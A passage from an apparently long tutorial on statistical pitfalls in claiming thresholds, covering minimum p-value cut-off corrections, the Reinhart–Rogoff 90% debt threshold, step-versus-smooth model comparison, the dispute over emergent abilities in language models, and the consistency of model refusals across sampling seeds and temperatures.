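When a researcher searches the middle 80% of the observed values for a cut-off, the smallest *p*-value must be about 0.002 to give a corrected *p*-value of 0.05. The required *p*-value shrinks as the search widens, and it approaches zero as the search approaches the full range. A report therefore has to state which part of the range the researcher searched, so that others can correct its *p*-value.

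Software is worth checking against the first row of the table. *R/function.MinPvalue.R*, part of a package for the statistics language R, contains both formulas. In the version documented in 2021, the Miller–Siegmund code uses the percentage of data above the upper limit instead of the fraction below it. When the same share of the data lies beyond each limit, the logarithm is usually zero, and a best *p*-value of 0.05 is corrected to only 0.12. The package's version of Altman's formula does not have this error.

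Both formulas suit a quantity with many distinct values but overcorrect when there are only a few. For the ten fares, a best *p*-value of 0.05 should be corrected to about 0.25, not 0.49. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the best *p*-value by the number of cut-offs, gives 0.45. For short lists of cut-offs, Holländer and colleagues recommend an improved Bonferroni correction that subtracts the probability that neighbouring cut-offs are both significant. It gives 0.29 for the fares.

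Even the simple Bonferroni correction changes many conclusions. In *Finding Optimal Cutpoints for Continuous Covariates with Binary and Time-to-Event Outcomes*, Williams, Mandrekar and colleagues (2006) looked for the number of hours between a patient's last dose of a blood-pressure drug and surgery that best predicted dangerously low pressure under anaesthetic. The best of 27 cut-offs was nine hours, with a *p*-value of 0.020. For that many cut-offs, Bonferroni requires a *p*-value of 0.002 or lower, and the Miller–Siegmund formula adjusts 0.020 to 0.339.

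### How far the estimates go wrong

Holländer and colleagues searched the records of 109 breast cancer patients for the best cut-off for the S-phase fraction, the percentage of tumour cells that are copying their DNA. The best cut-off was 10.7%, with a *p*-value of 0.007. Patients above it had 2.37 times the risk of relapse or another adverse event, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.27 to 4.43. After correction for the search, the *p*-value was 0.123.

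They then shuffled the S-phase values among the patients, which destroys any real connection with survival, and repeated the search. The best *p*-value fell below 0.05 in 44 of 100 shuffles, and the corrected *p*-value did so in 5. None of the 100 uncorrected risk estimates was close to "no effect", although there was no real effect in any of the shuffles.

Choosing the cut-off from the data makes confidence intervals unreliable, as well as *p*-values. In 1,000 simulated data sets of 100 patients, with no real effect, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true value only 59.5% of the time. The usual formula assumes the cut-off was fixed in advance, so it omits the uncertainty from choosing it. The problem is worst for small effects. When the true risk ratio was 1.8 or more, the ordinary intervals contained it at least 95% of the time.

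A study of real questionnaire answers clearly shows the best cut-off moving from sample to sample. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, pooled 44,503 people from 100 studies and treated them as a whole population, in which the best cut-off was a score of 8 or more. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes and picked the best cut-off in each sample. Their criterion was the Youden index, which is sensitivity (the share of depressed people the test catches) plus specificity (the share of others it clears), minus one.

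| People per sample | Range of chosen cut-offs | Samples that chose 8 | Overstatement of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 to 21 | 17% | 6.4 points |
| 1,000 | 5 to 11 | 33% | 1.8 points |

Only 10% of the population had major depression, so a sample of 100 contained about ten cases. Sensitivity depends only on those ten people, which is why it was overstated while specificity stayed within one point. A threshold experiment on a rare behaviour has the same weakness, even if the total number of responses looks large. Many researchers still recommend the cut-off they found. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression screening, in which 76% found a best cut-off different from the standard one, and 40% of those recommended using the new cut-off.

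Even when the data contain a real step, a cut-off chosen from them can be wrong. Porthun and Wienke (2025), in *Comparison of multivariable methods for determining cutpoints of biomarkers*, built a true cut-off into 81,000 simulated data sets and tried to recover it with nine methods, including the minimum *p*-value. In most scenarios the estimates were too close to the median of the marker, and the error grew as the true cut-off moved away from the median, as samples got smaller and as more patients dropped out of observation. The choice of levels in a threshold experiment can therefore bias the estimate. If most of the tested levels lie below the true step, the best cut-off will tend to be too low.

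### The best dividing line and the switch point

When the response is gradual, the cut-off that best separates the results can be far from the switch point. In the "Gradual, later" column of the ticket table, the switch point is €125, but the best cut-off falls between €100 and €110. The model booked 91% of the time below that cut-off and 50% of the time above it, and the *p*-value is so small that correcting for the choice of cut-off would not make the difference non-significant.

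So the correction establishes only whether the response changes with the fare. To find out whether the change is abrupt, the researcher has to compare a model with a break to a smooth curve. If the response declines in a straight line over evenly spaced levels, the difference between the average above the cut-off and the average below it is the same wherever the researcher places the cut-off. The *p*-value is smallest where the two groups are equal in size, so the "threshold" falls in the middle of the tested range.

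### Why the same data always agree

Checking that a cut-off is stable is nearly worthless if the check uses the same data that was used to choose it. Suppose there is no real effect and the search gives a best *p*-value of 0.01 (*z* = 2.58). The researcher fixes that cut-off, draws 1,000 bootstrap samples from the original responses and tests it in each. The new *z*-values scatter around 2.58 with a standard deviation of about one, so more than 99% of the samples will show a difference in the same direction, and about 73% will show a significant one. In fresh responses from the same model, the difference would go in that direction half the time and be significant in that direction in 2.5% of experiments.

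The bootstrap samples agree because they contain the same chance variation that led to the choice of cut-off. Splitting the data into two random halves afterwards has the same problem, since both halves were used to choose the cut-off. A search that finds the true cut-off can still overestimate accuracy. In the samples where Levis and colleagues found the true cut-off of 8, the estimated sensitivity was too high on average.

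Polley and Dignam describe a common version of this mistake, which statisticians call resubstitution. Two teams studying lymphoma looked for the percentage fall in a tumour's uptake of a radioactive sugar that best predicted survival, and found 65.7% and 66%. Each team then divided the same patients at its chosen cut-off and cited the gap between the survival curves as strong evidence for the measure. The gap was bound to look good because the cut-off had been chosen to predict survival in those patients. The closeness of the two cut-offs is better evidence than either *p*-value, provided the second team did not start from the first team's figure.

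Adding other variables to the analysis can disguise the problem. Holländer and colleagues discuss a breast cancer study that chose a cut-off for the protein VEGF by the lowest *p*-value and the highest relative risk. The study then used this cut-off in a model with tumour size, grade and other known factors, where VEGF still had a *p*-value of 0.017. The model was not an independent test, because the cut-off came from the same patients. Correcting the *p*-value with Altman's formula raises it to about 0.24.

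### Remedies and what they cost

Correcting the *p*-value is the easiest remedy, since it needs no new data and a reader can apply it to someone else's published result. However, it doesn't correct the exaggerated difference or the narrow interval, and it makes real effects harder to detect. In Holländer and colleagues' simulations with a true risk ratio of 1.65, the uncorrected search found a significant result in 91% of data sets and the corrected one in 45%. Much of this drop is not a real loss of power, because the uncorrected search also found a significant result in 43% of data sets that had no effect.

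A permutation test makes the correction using the data themselves. The researcher shuffles the fares among the 500 responses, keeping 50 responses at each fare, then runs the whole search again and records the best result. After *B* shuffles, of which *b* gave a result at least as strong as the original, the *p*-value is (*b* + 1)/(*B* + 1). This works with any number of levels and any measure of separation, and it takes only computing time, with no new responses from the model. Related responses, such as several from one conversation, must be kept together in the shuffle, or the *p*-value comes out too small. The researcher must also repeat the search after each shuffle, because holding the chosen cut-off fixed fails to correct for having chosen it from the data.

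For an honest interval, Holländer and colleagues repeat the search inside a bootstrap. Each resample gets its own best cut-off and its own estimate of the effect. They also shrink each estimate, multiplying the logarithm of the risk ratio, β, by

*c* = (β² − Var(β)) / β²

which reduces weak effects most. With 100 resamples per data set, the intervals contained the true value 95.2% of the time when there was no effect. The price is width. In the S-phase data the estimated risk ratio fell from 2.37 to 2.10, and the interval now ran from 0.74 to 5.97, so the data could not even settle whether a high S-phase fraction was harmful.

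Cross-validation uses every observation both to search for a cut-off and to test one, but never for both at once. In Williams and colleagues' two-fold version, the researcher splits the data at random, finds the best cut-off in each half, and uses it to label the observations in the other half as high or low. A single test then compares all the highs with all the lows. Faraggi and Simon (1996), in *A simulation study of cross-validation for selecting an optimal cutpoint*, compared this with a corrected *p*-value. Both kept false positives close to 5%. Cross-validation had more power when the true effect was small, and the corrected test had about 10% more when the effect was large. Estimates from the searched cut-off overstated the relative risk by about 10%, while cross-validated estimates understated it by 5% at most. For a threshold claim, the drawback of cross-validation is that it produces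 two cut-offs, often different, and tests the procedure that found them. If a paper then reports one cut-off from the full data, that cut-off has not itself been tested.

Holding out part of the data allows a specific cut-off to be tested, but leaves less data for finding it. Porthun and Wienke compared searching all the data with searching half of it, using the same criterion. When the true cut-off was far from the median, the estimates from half the data scattered almost four times as widely and had five times the bias. In records of 500 heart attack patients, the half-data search put the best cut-off for heart rate at 100 beats per minute, while a closely related search of the full data put it at 83, a difference that moves 140 patients from one group to the other.

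Researchers who test a finished AI model can usually avoid this trade-off. They can search all the responses they have, write down the cut-off, and then collect a new batch to test it. Levis and colleagues found that a cut-off fixed in advance gave accurate estimates on average at every sample size, even with 100 people. If researchers adjust the cut-off after seeing the new batch, that batch becomes search data and they need another one for the test. A new batch rules out only sampling luck, as does any repeat that changes only the sampling seed. When each data point is a separately trained model, a new batch may be too expensive, and permutation and cross-validation are the realistic choices.

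The remaining option is to leave the levels undivided. Polley and Dignam show that dividing them can hide a relationship, using the ratio of two types of white blood cell in 605 breast cancer patients. Splitting the patients at the median ratio gave no significant difference in survival (*p* = 0.27). A curve with a squared term, fitted to the same patients, gave a *p*-value below 0.0001, because risk did not rise or fall steadily with the ratio. Faraggi and Simon also found a substantial loss of power when they used cut-offs on a continuous relationship. The researcher must choose the shape of a fitted curve and can choose badly. But a fitted curve is usually the best test of the claim that a model's behaviour changes with the level, and it needs no search for a cut-off. Someone who has to act on the result can still choose a cut-off afterwards, at whatever probability matters for the decision.

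### Searches over more than the cut-off

These corrections account only for the choices that the researcher reports. In the ticket study, the researcher could count either bookings or replies that recommend the train. If a second model grades the replies from 1 to 10, the pass mark could be 6, 7 or 8. Refusals could count as declined bookings or be excluded. Keeling and colleagues reasonably grouped refusals with the choices that gave up points, but excluding them would also have been reasonable. Each option gives a slightly different response curve and another chance of finding a striking break.

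A hidden search inflates the false-positive rate more when its options overlap less. Applying a second pass mark to the same replies adds little because the two curves are similar, but searching separate groups of data adds a lot. Suppose a researcher runs the experiment on four unrelated models, none of which responds to the fare, and searches nine cut-offs in each. If each search has a 25% chance of producing a "significant" threshold, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. If the paper presents only the model with the clearest threshold, readers have no way to know that the others were searched.

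The range of fares tested can change the best cut-off even when the effect is real. In the "Gradual, later" column, the best cut-off was between €100 and €110. If the researcher drops the fares above €100 as unrealistic after seeing the results, the best cut-off moves to between €80 and €90 and is still highly significant. The direction of the test is a smaller choice, but people often overlook it. The formulas above allow for a rise or a fall. A researcher who sees a fall and then reports a one-sided test, as though only a fall had been of interest, halves the *p*-value without justification.

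In simulations, Polley and Dignam fitted a model to 200 patients using either 5 or 50 variables, only two of which were related to the outcome. They scored the model by the probability that it ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. With 5 variables, the median score was 0.75 in the data used for fitting and 0.73 in a large new population. With 50 variables, the median was higher in the fitting data, at 0.87, but lower in the new population, at 0.64.

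A permutation test can account for these choices if the researcher can write them into the program. After each shuffle, the program tries every metric, pass mark, range and subgroup that the researcher tried, and keeps the best result. The program cannot repeat a judgment made by eye, such as deciding from a plot that two fares were outliers, so a threshold that depends on such a judgment must be tested on new data.

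### The 90% debt threshold

In economics, a few such choices helped produce a famous threshold. Reinhart and Rogoff (2010), in *Growth in a Time of Debt*, sorted the yearly records of 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009 into four groups by public debt as a share of GDP, with cut-offs at 30%, 60% and 90%. They reported "no obvious link between debt and growth until public debt reaches a threshold" of 90%. Above that, average growth was −0.1% a year, compared with about 3% in the group below. Politicians in the United States and Europe cited the finding to argue for cutting public spending.

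There is no sign that Reinhart and Rogoff searched for the cut-off. They based the four debt groups on an interpretation of earlier literature, according to a footnote in a follow-up paper, *Debt and Growth Revisited*. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth*, obtained the working spreadsheet and found three main problems with how the data were handled. A formula left out five countries by mistake. The early postwar years of Australia, Canada and New Zealand were missing without explanation. Each country's average counted equally, however many years the country had spent in the group. Herndon and colleagues recalculated average growth for debt above 90% of GDP with each problem alone and in combination.

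| Calculation | Average growth above 90% debt |
|---|---|
| All available data, each year counted equally | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet error only | 1.9% |
| Missing years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weight for each country only | 1.9% |
| Missing years and equal weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three and a copying error | −0.1% |

Together the three problems lower the figure by 2.2 points, but each alone lowers it by only 0.3, so anyone who checked them one at a time would have called the result robust. Most of the interaction comes from New Zealand, which had five years of very high debt, with average growth of 2.6%. Four of those years were missing, which left only 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. Because each country was weighted equally, that one year made up a seventh of the total, as much as 19 years of British data.

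Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledged the spreadsheet error but defended the weights. They had a point, which Herndon and colleagues partly concede. Successive years in one country resemble each other, so 19 British years do not provide 19 times as much information as one, and counting them as if they did would be pseudo-replication. That supports some weighting between the two extremes, but it hardly justifies giving one bad year in New Zealand the same influence as 19 years in Britain.

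The recalculated average growth rates for the four groups, from least to most debt, are 4.2%, 3.1%, 3.2% and 2.2%. Growth is one percentage point lower above 90% than in the group just below, but the drop at 30% is slightly larger, so these averages give no reason to treat 90% as the boundary. The analysis used only three cut-offs, so it could not have placed a threshold at any other debt level.

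Before the re-analysis appeared, Égert (2012) wrote in *Public debt, economic growth and nonlinear effects* that "a string of recent empirical papers broadly validates this threshold value". But the advanced economies have only one postwar history, and studies that draw on the same years cannot count as independent repeats.

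## Telling a break from a steep but smooth curve

In the "Gradual, same place" column of the train-ticket table, bookings fall by three to seven with each fare increase, with no break. Fitting a step to these counts still gives a breakpoint between €90 and €100, with a booking rate of 78% below it and 22% above. The step fits far better than a flat line, but a fitted step always has a breakpoint, just as a logistic curve always has a switch point, so finding one is not evidence of a break.

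### Steps, kinks and smooth curves

A *step* has one rate below the breakpoint *c* and another above it. A *kink* is continuous, but its slope changes at *c*:

*y*(*x*) = *a* + *b*₁ min(*x* − *c*, 0) + *b*₂ max(*x* − *c*, 0)

A *smooth* curve, such as the logistic, has neither a jump (a step) nor a corner (a kink). People call both steps and kinks "thresholds", but they have different consequences. *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold* (Hansen, 2017) fitted a kink to the relationship between debt and growth in Reinhart and Rogoff's long US series. A downward kink would mean that extra debt does more harm past a certain level. Growth would not suddenly drop there, so a country just past that level would be only slightly worse off than one just below it.

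A kink is also harder to locate. According to *Robust inference for threshold regression models*, if the true curve has a kink and the fitted model allows a jump, the error in the estimated breakpoint shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size. Halving the error then takes eight times as much data, rather than the four times needed for most estimates.

### Comparing the fits

A more flexible curve nearly always fits the data better, so a fair comparison has to penalize flexibility. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is 2*k* − 2ℓ, where *k* is the number of fitted parameters and ℓ is the log-likelihood. Lower values are better. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces 2*k* with *k* ln *n*, where *n* is the number of responses, so it penalizes each parameter more than AIC does when *n* is at least 8. The table gives the AIC of four fits to the ticket data.

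| Fitted curve | Parameters | AIC, original run | AIC, gradual decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 695 | 695 |
| Step | 3 | 179 | 528 |
| Logistic | 2 | 200 | 463 |
| Logistic with a free floor and ceiling | 4 | 171 | 467 |

For the gradual decline, the plain logistic curve fits best and the step is 64 points worse. For the original run, the step is 21 points better than the plain logistic curve, but most of that advantage comes from the highest fares rather than the drop, so it isn't good evidence of a break. The few bookings at those fares flatten the plain logistic curve, as stray responses did in the pain data, while the step's lower level can sit at 5%. A logistic curve with a free floor and ceiling fits better than the step by 8 points, with a transition width of about €9. BIC ranks the four fits in the same order in both columns.

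Both criteria count the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter, but the program can try it in every gap between levels, which makes the step model more flexible than that count implies. A slightly better score for the step model is therefore weak evidence of a break.

Another method is to leave out some data and see which curve predicts them better. Leaving out a whole fare level is a harder test than leaving out scattered responses, because the curve has to predict the rate at a fare that wasn't used in the fit. When the €60 responses are left out of the gradual decline, the best step predicts a booking rate of 76% at that fare and the logistic curve predicts about 90%, compared with an actual rate of 90%. This method works poorly right next to a break. If the missing level is €90 and the drop is somewhere between €80 and €100, a step gives no definite prediction.

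### Why ordinary *p*-values fail

The standard way to compare a simple model with a more complex one is the likelihood-ratio statistic, which is twice the difference between their log-likelihoods. If the simple model is true, the statistic usually follows a chi-square distribution. When the complex model has one extra parameter, a value above 3.84 gives a *p*-value below 0.05.

That rule assumes that every parameter of the complex model still has a meaning when the simple model is true, but a breakpoint has none in that case. If the booking rate is the same at every fare, moving the breakpoint from €70 to €120 does not change the true curve, so the estimate has no correct value to approach. As in the search for a cut-off, the program reports the largest of many statistics, but the chi-square distribution describes only a statistic chosen in advance.

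Davies described this problem in two papers, from 1977 and 1987, both called "Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative". The nuisance parameter here is the breakpoint, which exists only if there is a break. As a solution, Davies proposed an upper bound on the *p*-value of the largest statistic, based on how much the statistic varies between candidate breakpoints.

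In 1993, Andrews published critical values for the largest statistic. For one changing parameter and a search over the middle 70% of the data, the statistic has to reach nearly 9 instead of 3.84. Andrews (2003) reported in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* that the original values for eight parameters were too small. With those values and a common search range, a test meant to give 5% false positives gave 8.4%.

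In many models the right critical value depends on unknown features of the data, so no table can cover every case. *Inference When a Nuisance Parameter Is Not Identified Under the Null Hypothesis* (Hansen, 1996) showed how to obtain the *p*-value by simulation instead. Hansen applied the method to growth in US national output and found that sampling variation could explain a threshold effect another economist had published the year before.

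These tests usually compare a break with no change or with a straight line. To test a break against a steep but smooth curve, the researcher can fit the curve to the real data, simulate about a thousand data sets from it, and fit both a step and a smooth curve to each one. The *p*-value is the share of simulated data sets in which the step's advantage in fit over the curve is at least as large as in the real data. Like a permutation test, this corrects for having searched for the break's location.

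### How close together the levels must be

As a smooth curve gets steeper, it approaches a step, so no amount of data can prove that a change is instantaneous. Data can put an upper limit on the transition width, and that limit depends mainly on how far apart the tested levels are. Suppose the true curve is logistic, its switch point is halfway between two tested levels (the hardest position for detecting a gradual change), and the researcher collects 50 responses at each level.

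| Gap between levels, in transition widths | Rate of the rarer response at the two nearest levels | Chance that the data look like a perfect step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | below 0.01% |
| 1.5 | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 29% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 87% |

If the gap between tested levels is three times the transition width, a smooth curve will usually look like a perfect step. A gap of half the transition width is safer, because at least two levels fall between 90% and 10% wherever the switch lies. To find out whether the drop in the original run is narrower than €2, the researcher would have to test fares €1 apart between €90 and €100. The figures also assume no stray responses. If a model gives an odd answer 4% of the time at every level, a 3.6% rate next to the switch is easy to miss.

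### How the metric can create a jump

Closely spaced levels do not help if the scoring creates the jump. Suppose an answer consists of *L* tokens and each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability *p*^*L*.

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right, *L* = 5 | Whole answer right, *L* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
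| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

As accuracy per token (*p*) rises from 0.80 to 0.99, the score for 20-token answers rises from about 1% to 82%. For answers of *L* tokens, the score rises from 10% to 90% over a range of *p* about (ln 9)/*L* wide, which is about 0.1 for 20 tokens and 0.02 for 100.

A small test makes the rise look even more abrupt, because a model that gets most tokens right can still score zero. A model with 80% accuracy per token gets 1.2% of 20-token answers right, so on 100 questions it scores zero about 31% of the time. At 70% accuracy per token, a test would need about 3,750 questions to have a 95% chance of producing at least one correct answer.

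In practice, errors are not independent. One wrong digit in a sum can cause others, so mistakes cluster in fewer answers, and the share of fully correct answers is higher than *p*^*L*. The formula is still useful for checking whether scoring alone could produce a reported jump.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. In most of their examples, accuracy stayed near chance over several model sizes and then rose steeply.

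Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric had produced many of these jumps. They assumed that the average loss per token (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token) falls smoothly with the number of parameters *N*, as (*N*/*c*)^α with α negative. The accuracy for a whole answer is then

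accuracy = exp(−*L*(*N*/*c*)^α)

Under this formula, *N* must grow by a factor of 21.9^(1/|α|) to raise accuracy from 10% to 90%, whatever the length of the answer. On the logarithmic size axis that these plots use, a longer answer moves the rise towards larger models without making it steeper. The rise looks like a jump if few of the tested models lie within it. Schaeffer and colleagues used GPT-3 models with 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, and the last two differ by a factor of 26. If α is −1, the rise needs a 22-fold increase in *N* and could fit between those two models. If α is −0.5, it needs an increase of almost 480-fold, too large to fit between any neighbouring models in the set. The metric explanation therefore also requires the loss on the task to fall fairly fast as models grow.

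In the most direct test, Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same answers from GPT-3 models in two ways. On four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication, exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size. When they instead counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance on exact match.

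"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified there appeared under one of two metrics, exact match or a multiple-choice score that gives credit only if the correct option has the highest probability. That figure would mean little if most tasks used those metrics anyway, so the survey is weaker evidence than the paper's rescoring of the LaMDA models. In that test, jumps under the multiple-choice score disappeared under the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

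The emergence score that Schaeffer and colleagues used makes a smooth series look more emergent as models are added. It divides the range of performance by the square root of the median squared change between neighbouring models, so a straight rise over *n* models scores *n* − 1. They treated the score only as a hint and also used the hand-labelled cases.

Schaeffer and colleagues also showed that a metric can create a jump where nobody had reported one. They trained networks to compress and rebuild small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only images with an error below a fixed cut-off, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly. They claimed that some reported emergent abilities of language models were probably products of the analysis, but not that language models can't have such abilities.

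#### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pre-training loss, the average loss per token on the training text, instead of by size. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 sets of tasks. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight sets, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered examination questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, performance stayed near chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then climbed gradually, so the curve bends at that point but does not jump.

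For the two sets of examination questions, Du and colleagues also used continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option showed the same kink. The Brier score improved before the loss reached 2.2, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving all four options equal probability. The models were therefore becoming less confident in wrong answers without doing better than guessing. These results are good evidence against the claim that a continuous metric always removes the threshold, but they don't cover the word problems, which were scored only by exact match. Du and colleagues also relied on plots and correlations, without testing the kink against a smooth curve that starts almost flat. The 2.2 threshold applies only to their training text and their way of splitting it into tokens.

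Zhao and colleagues found that results across training seeds can stay bimodal under continuous loss metrics. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that models switched abruptly back and forth between ways of responding during training. These switches also remained under a continuous metric, the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one. The same models were stable on ten common benchmarks.

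Several measures changing together does not establish that the change is a break. In a much smaller experiment, described in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a 3.6-million-parameter model on Shakespeare, one character at a time, with five training seeds. They report that several measures changed together around epochs 230 to 250 (an epoch is normally one pass through the training text), while the loss fell smoothly. The average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters, and the number of different misspelled words peaked and then fell.

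Hong and Hong describe their measures as continuous and argue that the agreement between them rules out an artefact of the metric. But all the measures depend on sorting words into correct and incorrect, and a word counts as correct only if every letter is right. A smooth gain in accuracy per letter would make longer correct words appear late and quickly, as in the *p*^*L* formula. The peak in misspellings could also come from two smooth trends, since longer words can be misspelled in more ways while better spelling reduces errors. The location is also less definite than a 20-epoch band suggests. Hong and Hong describe step 300 as still "approaching transition", and growth in the correct vocabulary speeds up from step 250 to step 400. The change looks repeatable across five seeds, but Hong and Hong did not compare a break with a smooth curve.

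#### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree, partly because they are making different claims. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses the metric explanation, the loss threshold and a third view, which attributes many supposed emergent abilities to a mixture of memory, linguistic knowledge and learning from examples in the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still introduces emergent abilities as ones that "appear suddenly", but adds that others have disputed this.

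The evidence favours continuous metrics for prediction. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a study of 25 sets of training text in which such metrics made results on five benchmarks over 80% predictable from 0.01% of the target computing power. It also describes PassUntil, a method that can measure very low success rates on individual tasks and predict those of larger models. However, a predictable curve is not necessarily smooth, because it can have a kink at a known loss. Even a smooth rise can surprise people if their test is too small to detect its beginning.

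*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats emergence as better supported if it survives changes of metric, task difficulty and prompt, and if researchers can find an internal mechanism behind it. By that standard, many of the early jumps are poor evidence of a sudden change inside the models. Rescoring the same answers removed some of them, and few of the rest have had the other checks. The kinks in Du and colleagues' examination results are better evidence, but a smooth curve could still explain them.

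### When pass or fail is the right metric

A pass-or-fail metric is right when a partly correct answer is useless. A bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account, and a computer program with one wrong symbol may not run. If a user needs 95% of 20-token answers to be entirely right, accuracy per token must be at least 99.7%. For that user, the steep rise in whole-answer accuracy is real and shows when the system becomes useful, but it doesn't show that anything changed abruptly inside the model. Some behaviours are pass or fail by nature, such as whether the ticket model makes a booking.

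A continuous metric can hide a real break. Suppose a model copies the first 19 tokens of a 20-token answer from the question, and only the last token requires calculation. If the model suddenly learns the calculation, whole-answer accuracy jumps from 0% to 100%, but per-token accuracy rises only from 95% to 100% because it mostly measures copying. Scoring the same answers both ways, then looking at the tokens that decide whether an answer is right, would reveal the break. If the pass-or-fail score is the one that matters, the test needs enough questions to measure low success rates.

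### What a threshold should leave in pooled data

In *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data*, Hillebrand and colleagues (2020) tested for thresholds in 4,601 measured effects from published meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. They divided the effects into 36 sets, each covering a pressure such as warming, fertiliser or fishing. All the effects came from field experiments and observations of whole communities or ecosystems.

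Hillebrand and colleagues looked for three signs. If pressure matters, the size of the response should change as pressure increases. If ecosystems have thresholds, the spread of responses should widen at pressures where some ecosystems have crossed their threshold and others have not. If crossing a threshold puts an ecosystem into a different state, the responses should also be bimodal. For the first two signs, they used permutation tests, shuffling each set 10,000 times.

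The response changed with pressure in 23 of the 36 sets, and the spread changed in eight. No set was bimodal. Of the eight with a changing spread, two became narrower, and three became wider only at the highest pressure, which may simply mean that a huge impact transforms any ecosystem. That left three sets consistent with a threshold, covering the effects of land use on mammals, warming on corals and fertiliser on soil microbes. One set on rainfall and soil seemed to have a break, probably because it lacked data at intermediate levels.

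These tests could have missed a real threshold. In simulations with known thresholds, the test for two clusters lost almost all its power with moderate noise, so finding no bimodal set is weak evidence against thresholds. Pooling can also hide thresholds when ecosystems switch at different levels. Suppose ten AI models each stop booking abruptly, one at €55, the next at €65 and so on up to €145. Their pooled booking rate falls steadily, by ten percentage points for every €10 increase in fare, even though each model has a sharp threshold. Plotting each model separately would reveal the thresholds, because each model's booking rate would be either 0% or 100% at every fare.

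Lade and colleagues (2021) made this objection in *Empirical pressure-response relations can benefit assessment of safe operating spaces*, and pointed to extensive evidence of thresholds in particular ecosystems. Hillebrand and colleagues (2021) agreed that such thresholds exist but replied that a list of positive cases does not show how common thresholds are. A study that looks for a threshold and finds none is hard to publish on its own. The data Hillebrand and colleagues used largely avoided this publication bias because the original researchers had not been looking for thresholds.

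## Repeating the run with new samples, settings and wordings

Even if a break fits the data better than any smooth curve, it may appear only in one batch of answers to one prompt. Changing the settings or the wording often moves a threshold more than chance variation between samples does.

### What identical answers rule out

Suppose the ticket model books in all 50 runs at €50. If its true rate of declining at that fare is *q*, the chance of 50 bookings is (1 − *q*)⁵⁰, which stays above 5% until *q* reaches 5.8%. So the model could be declining almost 6% of the time. (The 7% limit for the pain data came from a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider.) For *n* identical answers, the limit is roughly 3/*n*. With five identical answers, the true rate of the other answer could still be as high as 45%, and it takes 299 to bring the limit below 1%.

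A hidden 6% hardly affects the switch point, but it matters a lot for a claim that a model *never* does something below a certain level, a kind of claim often made in safety testing.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how consistently models refuse harmful requests. Four open models (7 to 12 billion parameters) each answered 876 such requests 20 times, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled all 70,080 responses as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the share of requests whose label changed at least once.

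| Model | All 20 responses | Five at temperature 0 | Five at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

These percentages depend on how many responses Larsen collected. If a model gives an unusual answer 2% of the time, at least one appears in 10% of sets of five responses and 33% of sets of 20. Part of the gap between the first column and the others exists because 20 responses offer more chances to differ.

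Some of the changes at temperature zero came from the judge, Haiku. Qwen 2.5 wrote the same text five times for each of 154 requests, and Haiku still gave mixed labels for nine of them. Llama did the same for 643 requests, and Haiku gave mixed labels for one. Haiku was running at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed.

Larsen recommends one response per request at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when pooling results from several temperatures. Larsen bases this on how often a small sample of responses from Llama 3.1 8B matched the "ground truth", which is the majority label among all the responses Larsen sampled from. A single response matched it 98.7% of the time at temperature zero, 90.3% at temperature 1, and 92.5% with all temperatures pooled. Some of this agreement arises because the sampled responses also count toward the majority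 label.

Comparing responses with a majority they helped determine can inflate agreement. If a model refuses a request exactly half the time, the majority among five responses is down to chance, and a new response matches it half the time. But a response drawn from the five matches it 69% of the time, the majority of three drawn from the five matches it 81% of the time, and the majority of all five always matches. Most of the 876 requests nearly always got a refusal, which keeps the average agreement high and hides the problem in the borderline requests.

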